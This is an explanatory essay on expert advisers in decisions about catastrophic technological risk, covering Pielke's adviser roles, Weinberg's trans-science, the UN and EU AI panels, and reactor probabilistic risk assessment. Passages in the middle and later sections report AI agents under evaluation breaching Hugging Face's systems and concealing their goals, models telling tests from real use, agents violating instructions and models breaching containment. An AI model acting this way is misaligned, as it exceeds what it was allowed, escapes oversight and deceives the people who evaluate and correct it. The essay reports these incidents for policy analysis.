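# Expert advisers and policy analysts in democratic decisions about catastrophic technological risk

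## What advisers and analysts do, and why catastrophic risk is a hard case

Governments that license nuclear reactors, fund work on dangerous pathogens or write rules for advanced AI rely on people who know more about these subjects than ministers and legislators do. An expert adviser uses specialist technical knowledge to inform a government decision but has no authority to make it. A policy analyst compares options for a decision-maker, usually by estimating and weighing their consequences. Both jobs are hardest when they involve catastrophic technological risk, the chance that a technology causes so much death or damage that a society recovers slowly or never.

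In 1972 the American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg criticised the usual account of how experts and politicians divide the work, in which scientists supply the means and politicians choose the ends. In his examples, scientists say whether a trip to the moon is feasible, or whether supersonic airliners will cause more skin cancer, and elected politicians then decide whether the country should go ahead.

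Democracies have good reason to want the means-and-ends model to be true, because it seems to let them use expert knowledge without giving up self-government. *Expertise, Policy-making and Democracy* (Christensen, Holst and Molander, 2022) starts from what it calls the fact of expertise, which is that modern governments cannot decide well without specialised knowledge. Even a cabinet of experienced politicians cannot answer most of the technical questions that reach it. Yet handing too many large decisions to experts weakens citizens' ability to govern themselves. Under the model, voters can rely on a virologist's equations without checking them, and still have as much say as the virologist over how much liberty to give up for fewer deaths.

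The philosopher Jürgen Habermas called this arrangement "decisionistic". According to Christensen and colleagues, he doubted that anyone can cleanly separate the technical part of a political question from the rest, and he preferred a continuing exchange between scientific inquiry and public opinion. Weinberg similarly argues in *Science and Trans-Science* that political ends have repercussions that call for scientific analysis, and that technical means have effects that call for moral and political judgement. For example, a government that chooses nuclear power to provide cheap electricity also chooses to expose people living downwind to a small risk.

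### Who advises

Much official advice still follows the model, at least on paper. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has a standing committee of outside specialists, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. According to the NRC's page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee's legal task is to "advise the Commission" on the hazards of reactors and the adequacy of proposed safety standards. The committee does not issue licenses itself. In a July 2026 letter to the NRC's chairman, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, it supported a broad revision of the licensing rules "at a high level" but warned that the drive to remove prescriptive requirements could introduce new safety vulnerabilities.

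The government also controls how much of this advice it asks for. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to cut the committee's functions to the legal minimum. On 12 November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman endorsed the change.

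Government evaluators run tests themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, aims to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A typical publication, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off. The institute had reported the first success against a small, weakly defended network only in April. Its staff can tell ministers what a model does under stated conditions, but ministers must decide how to respond.

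Other experts write international assessments that bring together existing research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and makes no specific policy recommendations. The United Nations has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members appointed by the General Assembly to serve in a personal capacity. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel calls its annual reports "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the UN has no power to review or approve its findings.

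Policy analysts work closer to the decision itself. At the NRC, agency staff drafted the licensing rule, including its numerical cut-offs, and the reactor committee then commented on it. Analysts outside government also write about the advisory bodies themselves. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, published by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy in April 2026, discussed the committee's reviews seven months before the NRC narrowed them. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining a think tank, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed.

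### Informing, recommending and campaigning

A person can hold any of these posts and do quite different things with it. The American political scientist Roger Pielke sorted the possibilities in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a later online series, describes four ideal types:

- The pure scientist does research and stays out of policy. Pielke suspects that this figure barely exists, since grants come with expectations of relevance.
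- The science arbiter answers a decision-maker's questions, so long as the tools of science can address them.
- The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single favoured outcome.
- The honest broker of policy alternatives clarifies or widens the choice, much as a travel website lists flights without telling the customer where to go.

A review in American Scientist explains that the roles rest partly on two views of democracy. In the view Pielke names after James Madison, interest groups compete and scientists lend their knowledge to one side like any other advocate. In the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts clarify the options for those who decide. Adler (2007), in *Devaluing Science*, quotes the book's definition of the honest broker, which leaves the decision-maker to narrow the choice "based on his or her own preferences and values".

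In Pielke's scheme, arbiters and brokers inform, but the scheme is less helpful about recommending. A committee that tells its agency a draft rule is acceptable has narrowed the choice, which Pielke defines as advocacy, yet he gives expert advisory committees as the most familiar example of science arbitration. The reactor committee's letter contains both information and recommendations, under the heading "Conclusions and Recommendations". It helps to distinguish recommending from campaigning. An adviser who recommends an option tells the decision-maker, usually on request, to take it, while a campaigner tries to bring it about by winning over the public, the legislature or the press.

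Pielke (2007) does not object to scientists who campaign openly, and in the book's last chapter he grants issue advocates "a noble role in any democracy". He worries about the stealth issue advocate, who presents a political preference as a scientific finding. A minister who receives such advice cannot tell which parts are evidence. Pielke thinks committees make better arbiters and brokers than single experts, because individuals have biases and rarely know everything relevant.

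Pielke's critics doubt that honest brokers exist. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans*, an essay published by the Society for Social Studies of Science, argues instead for what the political scientist Charles Lindblom called the thoughtful partisan. On this view, all analysis serves some constituency, and a good analyst admits this while still trying to help solve the common problem. This is a fair objection to the idea of an honest broker, because a broker has to choose which options to list and how to describe them. It does little to weaken Pielke's warning about stealth advocacy, since Lindblom's thoughtful partisans are open about their partisanship.

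An adviser's appropriate role depends on the dispute. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with national abortion policy. Everyone in the tornado's path wants to survive, so a good forecast nearly settles what to do, but no forecast can resolve a disagreement about abortion. Catastrophic technological risk resembles the tornado in that nobody wants a meltdown or an engineered plague, but people disagree about how much to give up to make one less likely, and there is often no good forecast.

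### Questions that science cannot answer

Weinberg's paper is about cases where no forecast is available. He used the term "trans-science" for questions of fact that can be put to science but that science cannot answer.

In one example, experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the increase is proportional to the dose, 150 millirem (about 0.15 roentgen) should raise the rate by half a per cent. That dose mattered because standard-setting bodies had accepted about that much per year for part of the population. Weinberg reported that checking this half per cent increase directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, and 195 million at 60 per cent.

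So many mice are needed because mutation counts in any two groups differ by chance, and the number of animals needed to distinguish an effect from chance grows with the inverse square of the effect. Weinberg's figures fit this. He estimated that roughly thirty times the dose would require about 10 million mice, close to one nine-hundredth of 8 billion. Extrapolating from high doses does not solve the problem, because the result depends on the shape of the curve. Some indirect experiments pointed to a quadratic curve instead of a straight line. On a purely quadratic curve with the same doubling dose, 150 millirem would increase the mutation rate by 0.0025 per cent, two hundred times less than on a straight line.

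His other example is the catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimate its probability by tracing the component failures that could lead to it, and they reach figures such as one in 10 million per reactor per year. Weinberg called the calculations "obviously suspect", partly because nobody can prove that the engineers have thought of every way a reactor could fail. Nobody can check the figure by counting accidents either, because that would mean building about 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Even then, if the estimate were right, the expected number of accidents would be one, and the chance of seeing none would be more than one in three.

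Scientific and trans-scientific questions can arise about the same machine. Weinberg wrote that if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, all experts would agree that catastrophe follows unless the plant has further protection. But experts with sound credentials disagree about whether all the rods could ever fail together. A closely related question was still under discussion in July 2026. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out that in some microreactor designs, a surge in the chain reaction without an emergency shutdown could do much more damage than a loss of cooling, and that the draft siting guidance did not make clear whether applicants had to assess it. A companion draft treats events that start less than once in a million reactor-years as "non-credible", so applicants need not evaluate them unless another regulation requires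 it. This cut-off defines what applicants must analyse, but it does not show how anyone would know that an event is that rare.

Weinberg gave three reasons why science may be unable to answer a question. The answer may be too expensive to get, as with the mice and the reactors. The subject may vary too much. Social scientists can say something about the average behaviour of large groups but very little about one person. President Kennedy faced this problem in the Cuban missile crisis, when he had to estimate what Premier Khrushchev would do. And some questions, such as which branch of research most deserves support, concern what is valuable rather than what is true.

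The Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks found Weinberg's idea useful but muddled. In a letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, he objected that Weinberg mixes questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The objection is sound, because a more efficient way to count mutations would shrink the mouse experiment, but no instrument will ever measure which research is most worth having. Weinberg himself noted that engineers had learned to build reactors that emit a hundredth or less of the radiation the original standards allowed, which brought the dispute over safe doses much closer to matters on which all scientists agree.

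Advisers do not always say whether they mean "not yet" or "never". The difference matters because "not yet" is a reason to fund research and perhaps to wait, while "never" is a reason to decide now. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, said in July 2026 that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The word "currently" implies that a guarantee may become possible, but not that it will. The distinction matters less in Funtowicz and Ravetz's *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, which argues that the ordinary methods of applied science and professional consultancy no longer work when either the uncertainty about the system or the stakes of the decision are high.

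Weinberg concluded that scientists have a duty to say where science ends. He thought this duty was hard to fulfil for people with a position to protect. He observed that in the bitter American dispute over low-level radiation, neither side was quite willing to admit that the question could not be resolved. This was one reason he favoured formal hearings with cross-examination for trans-scientific questions.

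### What makes catastrophe a hard case

Catastrophic risks produce trans-scientific questions more or less by definition, because the events that would settle them have happened rarely or never. Advisers therefore lack both data and feedback on their estimates. A weather forecaster can check a forecast the next day, but an engineer who puts the chance of a meltdown at one in 10 million a year may never learn whether the figure was right. New technologies offer even less experience to draw on. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that the rules that guard against particular accidents in today's large American reactors grew out of experience with those reactors, and may not be enough for designs with new coolants and little operating history.

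Engineers normally make up for what they don't know by testing. They build a full-scale jet engine, run it and fix what breaks. As Weinberg pointed out, nobody builds a full-scale prototype of a giant dam or a large breeder reactor. Such a structure may stand for a century, so it would make little sense to wait for a prototype to show its weaknesses. Evaluators can test an actual AI system before release, but according to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Testing can also cause damage. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

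Waiting for better evidence is therefore risky. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 warns that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. But a government that moves too early can entrench measures that do not work, according to Bengio and colleagues, who call this tension the "evidence dilemma". Advisers can describe the dilemma accurately without resolving it for the minister. In its brief on the Hugging Face breach, for example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not predict severe loss of control, but it also declines to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The minister must still make a political choice about what to do in the meantime.

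The means-and-ends model also assumes that the people who bear the consequences can vote on the ends, but many of those exposed to catastrophic risk cannot. Radiation damage to genes falls on descendants, and a failure in one company's AI agents could, in the UN panel's judgement, spread across national boundaries. Weinberg defended public debate with the saying that the person whose shoe pinches can tell something to the shoemaker, but this defence offers little to people who are foreign or unborn. Someone has to speak for them, and experts are obvious candidates. Giving experts that role could easily lead to guardianship, the political scientist Robert Dahl's name for permanent rule by a minority said to be specially qualified by knowledge and virtue.

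Secrecy often makes estimates of catastrophic risk harder to check. Details that would let outsiders check an estimate about a weapon, a pathogen or a cyberattack may also help someone use one. Even in civilian nuclear power, the reactor committee prepared its July 2026 letter partly through six months of closed subcommittee meetings with NRC staff. Weinberg thought openness had made American reactors safer, even if it caused trouble for the experts. In the Soviet Union, where the public had no automatic right to join such debates, pressurised water reactors had no containment shells, the structures meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, until shortly before 1972. Soviet engineers had judged such an accident incredible. Weinberg acknowledged that the influence of the American reactor committee could by itself explain the difference between the two countries.

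## How advisers are appointed and whose interests they carry

Someone has to write an advisory body's mandate, nominate candidates, choose among them, pay for the work, set out what members must disclose and hold the power to dismiss them. Any of these arrangements can bias the advice before the advisers have looked at any evidence.

Three international bodies divide decisions between experts and officials in different ways. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for its member governments, which have a say at the start and end of every report. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI limits governments' involvement after they appoint its members. The scientific panel under the European Union's AI Act advises the officials who enforce that law.

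### Who sets the questions and approves the answers

Governments help define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports, as Tony Oweke explains in his Council on Foreign Relations analysis. Delegates approve each summary line by line, with the scientists in the room to object to wording that contradicts the full report. This makes it harder for governments to disown the findings later, but it also lets delegates cut accurate statements that embarrass them. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the IPCC's chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly in 2014 that delegates had removed about three-quarters of the draft summary's text on that subject because they would accept nothing controversial. The cuts did not affect the full chapter, but few ministers read the reports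 at that length.

The procedure is also slow. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, and a report on AI that took that long would describe systems no longer in use. Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

The UN panel's designers wanted something faster and more independent, but they disagreed about how far to exclude governments. According to Oweke, who took part in the negotiations, developing countries wanted a loose channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree, so they adopted a vague text. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's size, terms and outputs but provides no procedure for writing its working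 rules. A plenary of all member states decides the IPCC's rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval, whereas in the UN panel that job fell to two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, who are themselves panel members.

The resolution excludes military AI from the panel's mandate, so the panel can assess the risk that a company loses control of its AI agents, but not the same risk in an army. It also requires members to synthesise existing research. Oweke points out that industry funds much of this research, and that the research favours commercial applications over effects on society. The panel therefore starts with this imbalance, whoever its members are.

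The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the panel's first report, published on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. It warned that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions is accumulating, and described the institutions needed for independent risk assessment as "embryonic". No government approved the text. The panel's members presented it as a "broad consensus" and did not expect every member to endorse every point.

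Without governments setting the agenda, the panel's members set it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, noted that the panel's report concentrates on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk, and covers the harms of systems already in use in much less depth. That emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Without questioning those members' integrity, the critics objected that the panel had not explained how it ranked its topics, so readers could not tell whether the ranking reflected the evidence or the members' interests.

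The same objection returned after the panel's September brief on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, asked why the panel had chosen this incident for its first brief, and why it treated the breach mainly as a failure to align a model with its makers' intentions rather than as a failure of corporate oversight. The criticism is partly unfair, because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said when announcing the brief that the "immediate lesson" was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But it called the agents' own goals and concealment the more serious concern. That ordering matters to a minister, who might respond to misalignment with more research on AI training, but to poor corporate oversight by making companies liable for damage.

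The EU panel has less freedom to write its own rules. Under the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), members adopt the rules by simple majority, but only if the panel's secretariat has proposed them and agrees to them. The Commission supplies the secretariat, so it can block a rule that the members want.

### Who chooses the members

The Secretary-General's office ran an open call for the UN panel in the autumn of 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The criteria were outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders, with "due consideration" for candidates nominated by governments. Because there were so many applicants and the criteria were so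 broad, the officials who drew up the list had a great deal of discretion.

The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. Ukraine supported the initiative but abstained, citing a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. The American vote could matter more in practice because companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

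The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. This stops one country or company from packing the panel, but it doesn't limit how many members come from one industry. Oweke counts four members whose main posts are at large US technology firms. One of them is Joelle Barral, a French national, whom Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists as a senior research and engineering director at Google. Barral counts toward France's limit of two, and the nationality rule doesn't limit how many members work for American companies.

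One of the stricter proposals before the organisers, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025), recommended a core committee of scientists with no direct ties to industry or government, supported by four working groups. Four industry employees cannot outvote 36 colleagues, so on a panel that works by consensus their influence depends on what they know and how hard they argue. They may be the only members who have seen how a large AI company tests its products. If one of them says a safety measure is impractical, the other members may be unable to tell whether that judgement is technical or commercial.

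The EU's AI Act requires members of its expert panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, which keeps AI companies' staff off the panel. The European Commission gave avoiding conflicts of interest as the reason in the regulation that set up the panel. But the Commission selects the experts itself, after inviting applications, so a regulator is choosing its own advisers. An agency in that position could choose cautious advisers if it wanted to avoid a fight with industry, or alarmed ones if it wanted a fight.

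The EU panel also has more influence over particular companies than the UN panel does. Its tasks include advising on which models pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's call for members (2025), and the Act attaches extra duties to that classification. The panel can also formally alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, to a dangerous model. The AI Office then decides what to do.

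### Who pays, and what members disclose

The General Assembly gave the UN panel no dedicated budget. It asked the UN to support the panel from existing resources and encouraged governments, foundations and companies to contribute, provided the contributions are made public. The resolution does not bar AI companies from giving. The panel's first report lists as donors the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by technology wealth.

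Donors can influence a panel without interfering with its conclusions, for example by funding work on one subject and not another. They can also influence the staff. Many of the UN panel's members have other jobs and meet mostly online, so the people who edit and organise their drafts matter. According to the panel's first report, editing staff answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration. Tucker and colleagues would go further and separate the panel from its secretariat, which the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates. That office has its own policies to promote. Oweke recalls that governments were unwilling to entrust the secretariat to it and wanted to draw on agencies across the UN.

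Candidates for the panel must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations by individual members in or alongside the first report, and no account of how much each donor gave or on what conditions. They added that this was not evidence of capture. Disclosure practices vary widely among other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

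On 25 September, the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose work the panel assesses (Ahmed 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation. The UN's published safeguards require members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests, but they don't cover donors' investments.

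Some of those investments were already public. The Guardian, which has also received Omidyar money, disclosed that the Omidyar Network had announced a purchase of Anthropic shares in 2024. BizPac Review's *The Guardian's funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026), a hostile article in a partisan outlet, quotes the disclosure. The panel's first brief was about an incident at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. This doesn't show that a donor changed the brief, but a company criticised by the panel can point to a donor's stake in a competitor, and the panel cannot cite published terms for the gift in reply.

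Its critics have disclosed ties of their own. Tech Policy Press, which published both articles by Tucker and colleagues, has received Omidyar grants, and Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. The field has so few funders that a rule against all such ties would leave hardly anyone to appoint. It is more realistic to publish the ties and require members to recuse themselves from particular questions.

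### Who can dismiss them

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most committees of outsiders that advise the US federal government. Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and agencies must guard against improper influence from special interests and from whoever appoints the members. Committees must announce their meetings in advance, keep minutes, and normally meet in public, though agencies can close meetings for reasons such as national security or trade secrets.

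The Act does not guarantee members their posts. Officials who appoint a committee can usually dismiss it, and in 2025 several did so:

- On 20 January the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. This included the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications networks. He said he wanted to stop the misuse of resources and put national security first.
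- In late January the Environmental Protection Agency dismissed the members of its Science Advisory Board and its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. The agency said it wanted to reverse their politicisation under the previous administration.
- On 9 June the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends how Americans should use vaccines. Writing in the Wall Street Journal, he accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest and of approving vaccines too readily.

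Officials have good grounds to replace advisers who hide their interests, so Kennedy's charge that the vaccine committee had conflicts of interest is worth checking. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues, writing in the medical journal JAMA in August 2025, found that the share of the committee's members reporting a conflict had fallen from about 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. Reported conflicts were therefore rare by the time Kennedy dismissed every member. In March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the appointments of 13 of his new members, after finding that the department had probably broken the Act's balance requirement. The ruling suggests that the law limits whom officials can appoint more than it protects the advisers they dismiss.

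The government can also leave a committee's members in place and give them less to do, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with its reactor committee in November 2026. In either case, advisers who remain may learn which advice is unwelcome. Permanent tenure would remove that pressure but make it hard to dismiss biased or incompetent advisers. The usual compromise is a fixed term, ideally with dismissal only for stated causes.

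UN panel members serve three-year terms, and the founding resolution has no procedure for dismissing individual members. However, the Assembly may decide the future of the whole panel during a review scheduled for 2027. The panel also plans to publish its first comprehensive report that year, according to the United Nations (2026). Members who want the panel to continue will therefore have a reason to avoid offending governments while they are finishing that report.

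### Experts from companies, experts from foundations

Expertise on a new technology is concentrated among the people who build it. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models. AI companies have the unreleased models, the records of what went wrong in training and the computers needed to run large tests, and they can pay scientists more than a ministry can. A government that wants expert advice on the latest systems will therefore often ask the companies that built them.

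Keeping company employees off a panel does not end its dependence on companies. Tucker and colleagues observed that the UN panel warned about developers assessing their own products, then relied heavily on developers' evidence for its own claims about what AI can do. The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science* reported the panel's finding that existing safety tools often depend on the limited test data companies choose to disclose. An independent academic who works from a company's figures may know no more than anyone else about what the company left out.

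Some organisers openly appoint people from industry. On the day the UN panel released its report, the UN's telecommunications agency and a group of political and business leaders announced an AI for Good Global Commission, with the head of the software company Salesforce as co-chair. Common Dreams reported that its members included Amazon's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic. A commission like this can find out what companies would agree to, but it is badly placed to advise on whether they should be stopped.

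Philanthropists are another source of expertise, and one that has become almost as controversial. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding an organisation that paid for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics objected that a donor with strong views on catastrophic risk was paying the staff who briefed legislators about it. They also feared that the resulting rules, such as licences for advanced models, would protect the largest AI companies from competition.

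The charge reached the White House in November 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the president's adviser on AI, argued that public distrust of AI had been manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups favouring strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The donors included Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Both men were paying for advice on AI risk and had also invested in Anthropic, an AI company.

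Defenders of the fellowships answer that legislators need technical staff and will not get them otherwise. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Scientific societies have paid for fellows in congressional offices since 1973, and few people regard that as capture. The defenders argue that if philanthropists withdrew, many offices would rely on company lobbyists, whose employers have a more direct interest in the outcome.

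The defenders are right about the shortage, and a common source of money does not show that an argument is wrong or that the public's worries are artificial. But the shortage is not a reason for a handful of donors with similar views to choose so many of the people who fill it. Scientific societies from dozens of disciplines are unlikely to share one theory of which risks matter most, but a small group of funders may well do so, and may select fellows who find that theory persuasive without ever instructing them. Legislators can reduce the problem by asking who pays each fellow and by taking on staff from several sources. Public salaries would address it more directly, though they would not stop officials from hoping for a later job at an AI company.

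Advisory bodies can learn from company scientists without making them members. The UN panel may consult outside experts informally, and government evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute can test models themselves. The EU has added a legal power to demand information. After a special meeting on 9 October 2026, its scientific panel contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which the companies had lost control of models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to account for every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since. At its first in-person meeting, on 23 November, the panel was still deciding the scope of its own work on loss of control and other risks. Its members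 can now ask about things that only insiders know, but the companies still write the answers, so the AI Office needs people who can tell when an answer is incomplete.

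## Calculating the chance of an accident that has never happened

A new reactor design has no record of meltdowns, so engineers estimate the chance of one from how often parts such as pumps, valves and switches fail. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, combines the failure rates of the parts and steps that lead to an accident. Weinberg, who classed the chance of such an accident as a question of trans-science, thought the results suspect. Regulators still came to rely on the method, and reactors have now run long enough to test some of its early users' claims.

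### Fault trees and event trees

Analysts use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a leak in a cooling pipe, and splits at each safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Some paths end in a safe shutdown and others in a damaged core. A fault tree starts from the failure of one safety system and traces it back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. If any one cause would be enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. If several things must fail together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

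Suppose a cooling pipe leaks once in 100 years, and either of two backup pumps can then keep the core cool. Each pump fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 100 × 100, or 10,000, demands. Multiplying by the rate of leaks gives one damaged core in a million years.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each pump's failures have a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a flood in the pump room or a mistake by the mechanic who services both. These shared failures happen in 5 per cent of 1/100, or 5 in 10,000 demands. The other 95 per cent of failures are still independent, and they coincide in 0.0095 × 0.0095, or about 0.9 in 10,000 demands. The joint rate is therefore about 6 in 10,000, six times the first answer. A third pump would hardly help if the shared cause disabled it too, because all three would still fail together about 5 times in 10,000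 demands. An analyst who assumed independence would report one in a million.

Very small accident probabilities usually come from multiplying the probabilities of separate failures, so they are only as good as the assumption that those failures are independent. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, describes an early dispute about this in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). Around 1970 the manufacturer General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. At a West German reactor, a single manufacturing defect had already disabled the relays that trigger a shutdown.

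A tree can also be incomplete, because it contains only the failures that somebody thought of. For years analysts studied reactors running at full power and paid little attention to those that were shut down or running at low power. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a defence of the method by NRC staff, reports that a French study then found the risk of core damage in those states could be comparable to the risk at full power.

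Human behaviour is hard to represent in a tree. Operators misread instruments and skip steps, but they also rescue plants by improvising, as they did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Data are scarce for the rarest failures, so analysts fill the gaps with judgement. The resulting errors can make a plant look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Siu and colleagues note that early analysts, relying on expert judgement, estimated a higher frequency of initial disturbances than was later found in statistics.

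### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated American nuclear power until 1975, had a public relations problem when it ordered the first full assessment of this kind. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The AEC did not publish a mid-1960s update that raised the possible deaths to perhaps 45,000.

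Attempts to show that such an accident was rare had gone badly. One contractor, working from limited operating data, could show only that a reactor should run for at least 500 years, on average, between major accidents. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors might have two a year. A second estimate put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. The AEC's staff thought both estimates were useless.

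In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a new study. Wellock found that the people behind it wanted different things. The AEC's general manager hoped it would supersede the 1957 report. One commissioner, James Ramey, added a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones, which became the executive summary. Saul Levine, who ran the project day to day, wanted a tool that would help regulators solve technical problems.

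The final report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is also known by its number, WASH-1400. It took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The team studied the two types of water-cooled reactor in commercial use in the United States. They used event trees to define thousands of possible accidents and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. They then combined possible releases of radioactive material with weather records and census data, in 140,000 combinations, to estimate the harm to people nearby. Their main results were:

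- A reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors running, as planners expected by 1980, the chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country was 1 in 200 a year.
- An accident that killed 1,000 or more people soon afterwards had a chance of 1 in 100 million per reactor per year.
- The worst accident in the study killed 3,300 people soon afterwards, with a chance of about one in a billion.

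On these figures a typical meltdown would kill nobody, because the building and the soil under it would trap most of the radioactive material.

According to Wellock, the people who had paid for the study expected Rasmussen to confirm the old belief that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, but the 1974 draft put the rate at one in 17,000. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures rather than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on.

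Even so, the estimate was far lower than experience could support. American reactors of these types had run commercially for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By itself, that record rules out only rates above about one meltdown per 70 reactor-years, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The case for a rate almost 300 times lower had to rest on the fault trees and event trees.

Few policymakers or members of the public read beyond the executive summary, where the NRC reported that non-nuclear events such as fires, dam failures and earthquakes were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people than nuclear plants. It estimated that a hundred reactors were as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor striking an American population centre. It put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident.

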